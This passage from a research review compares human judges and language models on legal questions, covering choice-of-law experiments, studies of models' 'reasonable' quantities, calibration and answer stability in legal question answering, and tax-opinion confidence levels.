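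The counts below combine the two sympathy conditions and come from figures that Posner and Saran reprint.

| Governing law | Accident in | Both lived in | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming rule | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota standard | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota standard | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 |

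Ten of the 13 judges under the rule followed the law (77%), against 22 of the 48 under the standard (46%). The gap is large, but the evidence for it is weak because so few judges decided under the rule. If two of those 13 had gone the other way, the rate would have dropped to 62%. A test of whether the law had more effect under the rule gave p = 0.06, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if rules and standards had the same effect. In a regression on the same data, the gap was 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 62). Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had "at best weak evidence" that the law matters or that rules constrain judges more than standards do. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered.

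*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, their summary for a blog on conflicts between legal systems (posted by Lutzi, 2023), says that decisions were less predictable than they had expected even under seemingly clear rules, and that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. Only a slight majority of those judges, 26 of 48, did so.

Another problem with attributing the gap to legal form is that the Wyoming rule and the South Dakota standard also differ in content. The rule points to the place of the accident, while the standard points to the parties' home state. A judge who simply thought the place of the accident should matter more would have appeared to follow the law in Wyoming and disregard it in South Dakota.

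Judges may also have disliked the cap. Posner and Saran calculate that 31% of the judges applied Kansas law, but 46% would have if all had followed the law. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which would make sense if a standard gives a judge more room to avoid a result that seems unjust. But the rule left some room too, since the two Wyoming judges who wrongly refused to apply Kansas law both relied on an exception for public policy. A cleaner experiment would use a rule and a standard that select the same state's law on the same facts, such as "apply the law of the state where both parties live" and "apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship".

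### Mistakes and disagreement under the standard

If the 22–26 split under the standard reflects the distribution of expert opinion, an assistant should be about 50% confident on such a question. Whether it does depends on why the 26 judges departed from the expected answer.

Posner and Saran read these judges' opinions. In 14 of the 26, the judge said that the two friends lived in different states, because Rodgers had moved to South Dakota after the accident. Under the South Dakota test, however, what matters is where each friend lived at the time of the accident. This is a rule-like point inside a standard, and someone could look it up, like the birthday rule for the senior deduction. More than half of the departures under the standard therefore included an ordinary mistake.

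Without those 14 opinions, 22 of the remaining 34 judges (65%) applied the law of the shared home state. That figure is rough, because Posner and Saran counted errors only in opinions that reached the unexpected result, and some of the 22 judges may have been right for bad reasons. Still, it suggests that a raw vote count can make a question look more contested than it is.

Some of the remaining judges may not have been wrong at all. One of them applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and called the argument from the shared home state "trivial". Posner and Saran doubt that such a decision is an error. The legal text that South Dakota follows lists several connections for the court to consider, and a comment on it says only that the shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Judges who depart from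 it may be using the discretion that the standard gives them. (The example is not a pure one. The judge also supposed that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska because he was in prison there, which Posner and Saran's appendix lists as a factual error, since the materials say that he had lived in Nebraska all his life.)

Klerman and Spamann argued instead that the shared home state had "morphed into a rule" in South Dakota's application of the test. The same thing happened in Korobkin's example of the unheated apartment. If they are right, this was a core case and an assistant could reasonably be very confident about it, but if Posner and Saran are right, it was closer to the borderline and the assistant should have some doubt. The experiment cannot show which side is right, because both accept the same counts.

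### GPT-5 on the same case

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the judges' materials word for word and ran each of the eight versions 25 times, for 200 decisions. Like Klerman and Spamann, they defined an error as a departure from the law. GPT-5 made no errors, applying the expected state's law in all 100 runs under the rule and all 100 under the standard, and sympathy had no effect.

The researchers checked whether the model could have encountered the answers before. When they asked GPT-5 where the materials came from, it did not identify the experiment and several times wrongly attributed the materials to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They also repeated the study with a prompt telling the model it was in an experiment, and the results were identical.

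They asked GPT-5 for a decision and a one-paragraph rationale, and did not ask how sure it was. So the study says nothing direct about stated confidence, and the identical answers are only indirect evidence. Measured by repeated answers, GPT-5's answer stability was 1.0 under both laws, so it showed no more hesitation under the standard than under the rule. (A small amount of hesitation could have escaped notice. A model that gives the other answer 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of never giving it in 25 runs. Over the 100 runs under one law, the corresponding figure is 3%.)

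A model can give the same answer every time and still be unsure of it. A judge who thought the arguments favored Nebraska by 60 to 40 would choose Nebraska each time the case came back, because it is still the better answer. If GPT-5 likewise reasons to the likelier answer and reports it, it could make the same decision 25 times whether it would have reported 60% or 99% confidence if asked.

The written rationales are closer to what a user of an assistant would see. In the one that Posner and Saran print in full, GPT-5 calls a contrary case "distinguishable and not controlling" and concludes that Nebraska law applies, without suggesting that anyone might think the question close. But the human judge's opinion printed beside it is just as firm. Judges tend to write this way whatever their private doubts, and the prompt had told GPT-5 that it was a federal district judge. According to the University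 of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner also said in an April 2026 lecture that it was unclear whether the reasons AI systems give are the actual basis for their decisions. Posner and Saran could have obtained a stated confidence level simply by having the prompt ask for a probability.

The accuracy of a stated confidence of 100% would have depended on the claim it referred to. In one version of the case, a South Dakota court hears a dispute about an accident in Nebraska, and both friends lived in Kansas. GPT-5 chose Kansas law in all 50 runs, while 17 of the 23 judges chose Nebraska law. On Klerman and Spamann's answer key, full confidence in Kansas would get a perfect Brier score of 0. As a forecast of what one of these judges, picked at random, had decided, it would score 0.74, while a forecast of 26% for Kansas would score 0.19. Under the Wyoming rule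 with the accident in Nebraska, seven of the eight judges agreed with GPT-5, so full confidence in its answer would have scored 0.125 as a forecast. These numbers rest on few judges. GPT-5 was answering a question about the law, so its failure to predict the judges' decisions was not an error, but a client who wants to know what will happen in court needs the forecast.

In the same lecture, Posner said that when a case could go either way he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". One of his worries is that models trained on judicial opinions learn the official account of how judges decide, in which the law always determines the answer. If so, they may also learn to express as much certainty as the opinions do, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

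Posner and Saran ran the case on seven other models as well.

| Model | Decisions that followed the law | Effect of the kind of law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Better under the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Better under the rule |
| o4-mini | 79% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Better under the rule |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Better under the standard |

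Three of the seven models did better under the rule, as the judges did. Posner and Saran read the rationales of one of them, GPT-4o. All 21 of its errors came under the standard, in the versions where both friends had lived in Kansas. In 12 of the 21, the model relied on where the friends lived after the accident, a mistake the judges made at nearly the same rate. Its rationales in seven of the 21 mentioned that Nebraska has no cap, so a preference for full compensation may also have played a part. GPT-4o's answers varied under the standard, but much of the variation seems to have come from misunderstanding one fixed point of law rather than from being less sure. Correcting that misunderstanding would have helped a user more than lowering the model's stated confidence.

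The GPT-4.1 results give the clearest reason not to use the stability of a model's answers as a measure of its confidence. The model followed the standard 100% of the time and the rule 0% of the time. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have treated the shared home state as decisive regardless of the governing law. A researcher who looked only at repeated answers would have called the model fully confident about both laws, even though it was always wrong about the rule, which had the less disputable answer.

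### What 26 models call reasonable

The accident case had two possible answers, but Patel and colleagues asked for numbers, so we can see how far apart the answers are. They asked 26 models from six developers 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many hours of notice a landlord should give before entering an apartment, how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. Each model answered each question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people online, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal amount.

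The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones. The spread of the two sets of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together. For 22 of the questions, Patel and colleagues list the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between an answer and the middle answer. By this measure, the models' answers were closer together than the human ones on 13 questions, equally close on four and further apart on five.

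| Question | Spread of models' answers | Spread of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 0 | 3 |
| Price of a permit to demonstrate in a park ($) | 0 | 75 |
| Unexpected costs on a $10,000 building contract ($) | 0 | 500 |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again (percentage points) | 10 | 25 |
| Hourly attorney's fee for a charity ($) | 50 | 40 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 60 | 8 |

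The landlord question produced the most uniform answers, with most models repeatedly answering 24 hours. Patel and colleagues comment that the models treat a legal standard like a legal rule in this case, and they see a weaker form of this pattern in four other questions. Answers to those clustered at 5% of profits for a car maker's spending on extra safety features, $50 for the permit, zero data breaches a year for a technology company, and 12 months for an agreement not to work for a competitor.

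Some of this uniformity may be harmless. People's answers also clustered tightly on the data breach question, with a median deviation of zero. On the landlord question, a model trained on many leases or statutes with a 24-hour notice period would answer as these models did. It would be reproducing a real rule, even though the question was phrased as a standard. Patel and colleagues did not trace where the numbers came from.

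On other questions, the models agreed on a number that people did not favor. The median person thought an agreement not to compete could reasonably last six months, while the models settled on a year. For spending on car safety, the median person said 15% of profits, and the median model answer was 5%. A model's consistency would mislead a user who took its answer as a report of what people think is reasonable.

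The uniformity is weaker evidence of confidence than it might seem, and the same is true for GPT-5. Someone who knows that opinions on permit prices range from nothing to several hundred dollars should still give the same figure every time if asked twenty times for one best figure. Patel and colleagues asked only for that single number. To find out whether a model is aware of the range, a researcher would have to ask for it, for example by requesting the interval that would contain 80% of people's answers.

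They also ended every prompt with an instruction to give only a quantity, with no reasoning or thinking, so the study cannot show how that instruction affected the answers. Reasoning might have brought the answers even closer together, or it might have led a model to consider circumstances that change the answer. The instruction certainly removed hedges that an ordinary user might have seen, such as a remark that the proper notice is shorter in an emergency.

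Three other features of the design limit what it can show about rules and standards. First, it had no matching set of rule-like questions. Patel and colleagues contrast their questions with one about the minimum age for a US senator, which has an answer in the law, but they did not test whether the models answered such questions more uniformly. Second, the questions gave almost no facts, so much of the human spread may come from people imagining different apartments and different repairs. Third, the published figures combine all 26 models, so the wide spread on immigrant detention could mean that each model was unsure, or that each had its own fixed number and the models disagreed.

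The people in the survey were not legal experts, although the legal answer to many reasonableness questions depends partly on ordinary people's views. Across the 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly more similar to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated than to those of other respondents. On a scale where 1 is an identical pattern of answers, average similarity was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. An assistant that reports how many people would find something reasonable would have to estimate a share of the whole population, so these results give some reason to check whether its estimates lean toward the views of those groups.

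### Patterns without reliable numbers

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether models capture what influences people's judgments, rather than whether they give the same numbers as people. The article opens with a lawsuit over a television advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. The judge dismissed the claim because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as a real offer. She was applying a standard and evidently had no doubt about the result. Arbel objects that she had no good way to find out how the teenagers targeted by the advertisement had understood it.

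Models might supply that kind of evidence, but they are awkward to test. A model may repeat the textbook definition of negligence because the textbook was in its training data. If two versions of a story appear side by side in the prompt, the model may also give different answers because the contrast implies that the researcher expects them. To address these problems, Arbel treated each new session with a model as a separate participant. Nothing carries over between sessions, so a researcher can randomly assign one version of the story to each session and compare the average answers. Arbel used this method to repeat three published studies of lay judgment, with about 10,000 simulated decisions.

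The models reproduced the main patterns in all three:

- In judging negligence, they gave more weight to whether people usually behave that way than to the costs and benefits of a precaution. Textbooks rank these the other way around.
- In judging consent, they treated a lie about the essential nature of a transaction as more damaging than a lie about some other important fact, even when the second lie mattered more to the person deceived.
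- In judging contracts, they considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair.

Human participants had given the same counterintuitive answers, so the models were doing more than repeating legal doctrine. However, Arbel found that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. The models' numerical ratings overstate some effects and understate others.

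This fits with what Patel and colleagues found, and it has a consequence for stated confidence that neither study tested. On a standard-like question, an assistant may be more reliable when it lists the facts on each side than when it estimates how much they affect people's judgments. Suppose that 40% of people call a store careless for leaving a spill on the floor, and that 55% do when they hear that most stores would have cleaned it up. A model could usefully and correctly identify the extra fact as counting against the store, but wrongly put the new share at 80%.

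Arbel's method would also suit a study of confidence because it uses separate sessions. If a researcher puts a rule-like and a standard-like question in the same conversation, the model may lower its confidence on one because the contrast suggests that it should.

### When the wording changes

All these studies repeated the same prompt many times, which can miss variation caused by the prompt's wording. Suppose 20 out of 20 of a model's replies are "hobby" when the question is "Is this farm a hobby?", and 20 out of 20 are "business" when the question is "Is this farm a business?" Its answer stability is 1.0 for each wording, but its answers are evenly split across the two, and a user who tried only one wording would not see the split.

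Posner and Saran, in their review of earlier research, report that Waldon and colleagues (2025) found models ill-suited to legal interpretation, partly because slight changes in wording often produced very different answers. Waldon and colleagues also objected that models' training text does not reflect natural, ordinary language, which matters when a court wants the ordinary meaning of a word. In a separate series of experiments, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi found that answers were very sensitive to phrasing and differed considerably between models. Some models also change their answers to questions drawn from legal disputes when the wording stays the same.

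Rewording seems more likely to change the answer to a borderline question than to a core one, because a slight influence can decide the answer when the considerations are nearly balanced. None of these findings, as Posner and Saran describe them, compares rule-like with standard-like questions, so this remains a guess. A test would word each question in several neutral ways and count how often the conclusion changes for each kind of question.

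When Posner and Saran reworded their own prompt to tell GPT-5 about the experiment, none of its decisions changed. But the model had both sides' arguments and the full text of the cases. Someone who asks an assistant whether a landlord gave reasonable notice will usually supply only a sentence or two, and the wording may then affect the answer much more.

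## Confidence in legal question answering

The experiments in the last section varied the law but did not ask models how sure they were. Evaluations of legal question answering come closer to measuring confidence, but none of them sorted questions into rule-like and standard-like. The sorting below is based on reading their tasks, and some of it is debatable.

### Calibration on case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how often four language models hallucinate, or make up false information, when asked about thousands of US federal court cases. Even the best of the four gave false answers 58% of the time. The models are from 2023 and long out of date, but the study reports calibration for each task, which most newer work does not.

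Dahl and colleagues estimated a model's confidence as the share of ten randomized replies that matched its most likely answer. They never asked the models for a probability, so the results measure answer stability rather than stated confidence.

The table gives results for Supreme Court cases, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Question | GPT-4's error rate | ECE, GPT-4 | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, PaLM 2 | ECE, Llama 2 |
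|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| In what year was it overruled? | 81% | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Does it agree with this other case? | 46% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

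Dahl and colleagues concluded that the models were systematically overconfident and were worse calibrated on more complex tasks, such as judging whether two cases agree.

Whether two cases agree is the only question in the table that calls for interpretation. A reader could look up the other five answers in a law library. The results do not show that the models were overconfident because the question was open to interpretation. GPT-4's calibration was worse on who wrote the opinion, which is pure recall. The models also saw only the names and citations of the two cases, so they had to remember both opinions before they could compare them. The answer key came from Shepard's, a service that records how later decisions treat earlier ones. Dahl and colleagues left out the pairs with ambiguous codes, so the remaining pairs were probably closer to core cases than to borderline ones.

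The question of which court decided a case is equally rule-like for the Supreme Court and the appeals courts, but GPT-4 did much worse when it had to recall the answer. It was right for every Supreme Court case, because the citation identifies the court. A citation to an appeals court decision does not show which of 13 courts it came from, and GPT-4 was wrong on 49% of those cases, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36.

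The answer format also affects the result. PaLM 2 got 91% of the Supreme Court citations wrong, yet its ECE was only 0.03. A model that has not learned a citation tends to make up a different one each time, so the ten answers disagree and the measured confidence is rightly low. Guesses cannot vary this much when the only possible answers are "agree" and "disagree". Llama 2's ECE of 0.56 on that question is about what a model would get by answering "disagree" to all 5,000 pairs with full confidence, since that was the right answer for 43% of them. That Llama 2 did this is a guess, but repeated answers cannot distinguish a bias toward one word from certainty about the law. If a benchmark asks its standard-like questions in yes-or-no form ("Was the notice reasonable?") and its rule-like ones in open form ("How many days' notice does the statute require?"), repeated answers could show a difference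 in confidence that comes entirely from the format.

Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for the most interpretive tasks, such as stating a case's central holding, so they could not calculate an expected calibration error. Instead, they asked each question twice and counted contradictions. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 60% of the Supreme Court holdings. Calibration is easiest to measure when the answer is already on record, which is more common for rule-like questions.

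Dahl and colleagues also tried correcting the confidence afterwards. GPT-4's overall ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.03, and on the question about whether two cases agree, ECE was close to zero for all four models. A model that is right about half the time can get an ECE near zero by giving about 50% confidence for every pair. That confidence would match the model's accuracy, but it would not help a lawyer decide which answers to check, because it would be the same for all of them.

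### Cases that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, removed most of the need for recall. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 condense each into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. The model also changed the names to make other models less likely to recognize the cases. They then asked each of three models which party should win, 20 times per case, using settings that should make the answers as repeatable as possible.

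Judges had disagreed about every one of these cases, so the cases are probably much closer to the borderline than a random sample would be. Not all of them are standard-like, since judges can also disagree about how to read a rule.

| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court | Lowest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% | 79% |
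| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. It treats the share of matching answers as the model's confidence and assumes that the 20 answers split evenly whenever any of them conflicted. Even on that assumption, Claude 3.5 would average 95% confidence in answers that matched the court's only 53% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the summaries. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at the result, so the questions may be more evenly balanced than the original cases.

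A single answer can hide a lot of doubt. If a model names the first party in 14 of 20 runs and the second party in the other six, a lawyer who asks once will see a long analysis with a clear conclusion, but has a 30% chance of getting the minority answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had turned off the deliberate randomness, so the conflicts probably come from tiny differences in how the provider's computers carry out the same calculation. Such small differences can change the outcome only if the model was almost evenly balanced at some step of its analysis. Conflicting answers are therefore good evidence of doubt, but identical answers, such as GPT-5's in the choice-of-law case, are much weaker evidence of confidence.

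A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the models' conclusions depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the answers differed on that point. This looks more like disagreement over a borderline case than like the mistakes GPT-4o made on a fixed point of law in the car accident experiment.

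However, the conflicts mostly appeared on different questions for different models. If the openness of the law had caused most of them, they should have appeared on the same questions for all three. All three models gave conflicting answers on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as chance would predict. The correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. These might be higher in a sample that included easy cases, since every question here had already divided a court.

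The study's main limitation for comparing rules with standards is that it has no easy cases. Without a set of unanimous decisions, it can't show whether the models were less stable on these questions than on others. The models are also old. The newest, o1, gave conflicting answers to 14 of the 50 questions it received, although its randomness could not be turned off.

### Confidence after a change in the law

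In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026) gave 60 problems in Indian contract law to three consumer assistants: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the search assistant Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. For each problem, the assistant had to give a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

Fifty of the problems test established doctrine. The other ten concern specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. They deal mainly with a 2018 amendment to the statute that governs it. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to grant this order. Since the amendment, they must normally grant it unless an exception applies, which moves the question from the standard end of the spectrum toward the rule end.

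| Assistant | Right on established doctrine | Right on specific performance | Average confidence | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 of 50 | 7 of 10 | 9.4 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 40 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 8.8 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 36 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 9.1 | 19 of 19 |

All three did worse on the newer law, even though it leaves less to a judge's discretion. Some of the errors were about plain rules. For example, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, while the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice before the injured party can hire someone else and claim the cost. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the models' training data outweigh the amendment, but they acknowledge that their test cannot show this. The newer group also had only ten problems. If ChatGPT's seven errors had been randomly distributed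 among the 60 problems, at least three would have been in the newer group about 8% of the time.

John and colleagues emphasize the share of all 60 problems that an assistant got wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10, which was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. This measure depends on both how often an assistant is wrong and how sure it is when wrong. The last column of the table isolates the second by dividing by the number of errors instead. Meta AI gave a score of 9 or 10 to every wrong answer, so users got no warning from its scores.

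The study reports accuracy for each group of problems but only an overall average for confidence, so it cannot show whether the assistants were less sure about the newer law. ChatGPT's average confidence of 9.4 could reflect equal confidence on both groups, or a confidence of 10 on all fifty older problems and an average of 6.4 on the ten newer ones, which would be a large and sensible difference.

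The older problems allow a rough comparison of rule-like and standard-like questions, which John and colleagues did not make. The three assistants together got 27 of 30 answers right on offer and acceptance, where most of the doctrines are fixed, and 21 of 30 on damages and contract terms, where several problems involve judging what is reasonable or unconscionable. Both groups are small and contain both kinds of question, so this is only a hint that accuracy is lower on standard-like questions.

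One of the newer problems is whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it came into force. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that judgment in late 2024, leaving the point uncertain. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and gave its answer a confidence of 10. John and colleagues wanted the assistants to flag the uncertainty, but their prompt discouraged this by instructing each one to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict. They acknowledge that these instructions may have raised the scores.

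### When none of the options is right

If Hart is right about borderline cases, some legal questions have no correct answer until a court decides them. A model's confidence on such questions is hard to test, but two studies from 2026 tested the simpler matter of whether models detect that the answer is missing from the material provided.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used the CaseHOLD collection. Each item contains a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must pick which of five holdings (short statements of what a court decided) the passage cites the case for. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similar one from another case, and added a sixth option, "none of these", to every item.

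Six of the ten models tested were ordinary language models, which picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items where "none" was correct. The other four were decision models, a new kind that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items where "none" was correct, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items that contained the right holding. No ordinary model did that in more than 8% of them.

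Demir asked only one of the language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for its confidence, and only in a pilot on 1,000 items. When no holding was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

The stated confidence still carried some information. When Demir counted every answer below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the level a decision model achieved by vetoing doubtful answers. But a user would have to know not to rely on this model's answers when its stated confidence is below 0.90. Demir points out that finding the right cutoff takes a set of questions with known answers.

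These questions are closer to rule-like than standard-like because the court wrote down what it was citing the case for, and each option either matches that or does not. Poor recall does not explain the results well, since replacing the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna was therefore overconfident on questions that had fixed answers and supplied most of the relevant text. A model that picks the nearest holding when none fits might also pick a side when the law leaves a matter open, but that is an inference, and the confidence figures come from one model and one prompt.

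Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied questions closer to the borderline. They gave five models passages from confidentiality agreements, each paired with a statement, and asked whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They took the examples from an existing collection and relabeled them according to strict logic, which changed 89 of them from a definite answer to "open".

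In one example, the passage lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. Many lawyers would probably accept this, but strictly it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so Wang and colleagues labeled it open.

With a simple prompt, all five models most often erred by finding support where the new label was "open". This error made up 12% to 30% of all answers, depending on the model, while the reverse error made up 1% to 10%. The models seem to have filled gaps in the text with their own assumptions. Wang and colleagues did not report the models' stated confidence.

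Two human annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly over whether a passage supported a statement or left it open. Deciding whether a document settles a question can therefore take judgment. If a model reads a contract the way a practicing lawyer would, it may look overconfident under the strict labels but correct under the original ones.

### Asking models what they can answer

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether 20 models from several developers could predict their own success. Before answering each question, a model had to say yes or no to whether it could answer correctly. The questions came from six benchmarks and included 1,000 legal items. Each legal item asked whether a contract excerpt included a certain type of clause. The model had to say whether it could answer without seeing a formal definition of that type.

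For each item, Moran and Whiting calculated one score for the models' collective confidence that they would succeed and another for how well they did. The correlation between the two scores was 0.59 on general-knowledge questions but only 0.04 on legal items.

They also asked one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same yes-or-no question 20 times per legal item and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence score. They then measured how often an item the model got right had a higher score than one it got wrong. The result was 0.47, while guessing would give 0.50.

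A very simple program did much better, scoring 0.79. It used only surface features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before its yes or no, such as length and the number of hedging words. The question's features alone gave 0.66, so the model's reasoning contained signs of likely error that its yes-or-no verdict left out. A user might learn more from seeing this reasoning than from the verdict, although the program needed examples with known answers to learn which features mattered.

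The result on the legal items mostly concerns rule-like questions and provides little evidence about standards, because whether a contract contains a certain type of clause usually has a settled answer once the definition is clear. The models also gave only a yes or no, and might have done better with a scale. Being unsure because a definition is needed is also different from being unsure because one thinks lawyers would disagree.

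### LegalBench and the missing comparison

Moran and Whiting took their legal items from LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks. Its creators divided the tasks into six types, which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) relates to the usual stages of legal analysis:

- **Issue-spotting:** noticing which legal questions a set of facts raises.
- **Rule-recall:** stating the correct law, such as the federal rule on hearsay.
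- **Rule-application:** explaining how a legal rule applies to the facts.
- **Rule-conclusion:** giving the outcome under a rule that the prompt supplies.
- **Interpretation:** working out what a legal text means.
- **Rhetorical-understanding:** analyzing how a legal argument works.

LegalBench's task types do not separate rules from standards, because "rule" here means any legal norm. Rule-recall questions are nearly all rule-like, because there is a definite answer about what the law is even when the law is vague. Questions about outcomes can be rule-like or standard-like. One task covers hearsay, which has a fairly precise definition, while another covers personal jurisdiction, which can depend on whether a defendant's connections with a state are strong enough to make a lawsuit there fair. The interpretation tasks are also mixed, though many of their questions, such as those about spotting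 clauses, have settled answers.

None of the evaluations above reports confidence by LegalBench type. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tests ways of estimating reasoning models' confidence on 15 tasks from across the six types, and its sample of 21,167 questions would suit such a breakdown. Comparing confidence on rule-recall and rule-conclusion tasks would help to show how much of a model's doubt comes from not remembering the law. Comparing rules with standards would still require sorting the questions within each type.

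A direct test would need questions about core and borderline cases under both rules and standards. Several lawyers would answer each question independently, and the researchers would keep all their answers to estimate how expert opinion is distributed. Many of the questions could come from tax law, which has both fixed thresholds and tests of judgment, and some could come from European Court of Human Rights cases that divided the judges. All the questions should use the same answer format, given what happened with PaLM 2's citations.

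The model would see each question in two separate sessions, once with the relevant legal text and once without. Each time, it would give its answer, the probability that the answer is legally correct, and the share of lawyers it expects to agree. Having the text should remove doubt that comes from poor recall, so confidence should rise on the core questions that the model was unsure about. Much of the doubt should remain on the borderline questions, because the text does not settle them. If confidence rises just as much on those questions, the model is treating the text as if it did settle them.

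The two borderline groups would show whether the model's confidence depends on how open a question is or only on words like "reasonable". If lawyers divide equally on whether an ambulance may enter Hart's park and whether a money-losing farm is a business, the model's confidence should be about the same on both. If its confidence depends only on the wording, it would be too high on the ambulance question and low on the standards, probably including the case of the drunk driver outside the school.

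The test would have to be fairly large. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared a rule-based program with three advanced language models on nine LegalBench tasks. Its 25 personal jurisdiction questions were too few to detect accuracy differences smaller than about 20 percentage points. If a model is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 8 points with 25 questions, 4 points with 100 and 2 points with 400. A first version with 100 questions in each group could detect a gap of 15 to 20 points between groups, and would need 2,000 legal opinions with five lawyers per question.

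## Tax questions, from thresholds to judgment

The same payment can raise both a rule-like and a standard-like tax question. Suppose a woman owns a small company that pays her a salary of $300,000. Her tax on the salary follows from published rates and thresholds, given her filing status and deductions. But the company can deduct only as much of the salary as is reasonable pay for her work, and someone has to judge how much that is.

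A researcher who asks an assistant both questions can compare its confidence on them while keeping the taxpayer, the facts and the body of law the same. Tax is also useful because advisers already grade their confidence on a scale that affects whether clients pay penalties, and because the US government has for years run an automated tool that answers taxpayers' questions.

### How tax advisers grade their confidence

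In a formal opinion, a tax adviser rates the strength of a position, meaning a tax treatment the taxpayer wants to claim, such as deducting the whole salary. The usual ratings, from strongest to weakest, are "will", "should", "more likely than not", "substantial authority" and "reasonable basis". "Not frivolous" ranks below these.

Regulations define only part of this scale. The Treasury's rules for tax practitioners (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) equate "more likely than not" with a likelihood above 50%. A penalty regulation in the 2004 edition places substantial authority below that level and above a reasonable basis, but gives no percentage for either. Under that regulation, a position that is "arguable but fairly unlikely to prevail in court" has a reasonable basis but lacks substantial authority.

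The terms at the top of the scale, "should" and "will", come from professional custom. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, notes that "should" has no direct connection to the tax code or its regulations, while each level below it corresponds to a safe harbor from penalties. Smith's list stops at "should" and doesn't cover "will".

Most of the percentages are customary too. The Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, describes them as approximate and warns that not all the terms have clear definitions. Two lists published by the law firm Wood LLP differ on reasonable basis. *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before...* puts it at roughly 20% or 25%, while *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* puts it at about one in three. Both lists put substantial authority at about 40%, as does *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers*.

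| Level | Where the term comes from | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Custom | "Nearly assured" (Wood LLP) |
| Should | Custom | About 60% (Wood LLP) |
| More likely than not | Regulations | Over 50% (regulations) |
| Substantial authority | Regulations, with no percentage | About 40% (Wood LLP, *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers*) |
| Reasonable basis | Regulations, with no percentage | 20% to 33% (Wood LLP) |

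A client who reads that a deduction "should" succeed may not realize that the word can mean 60%.

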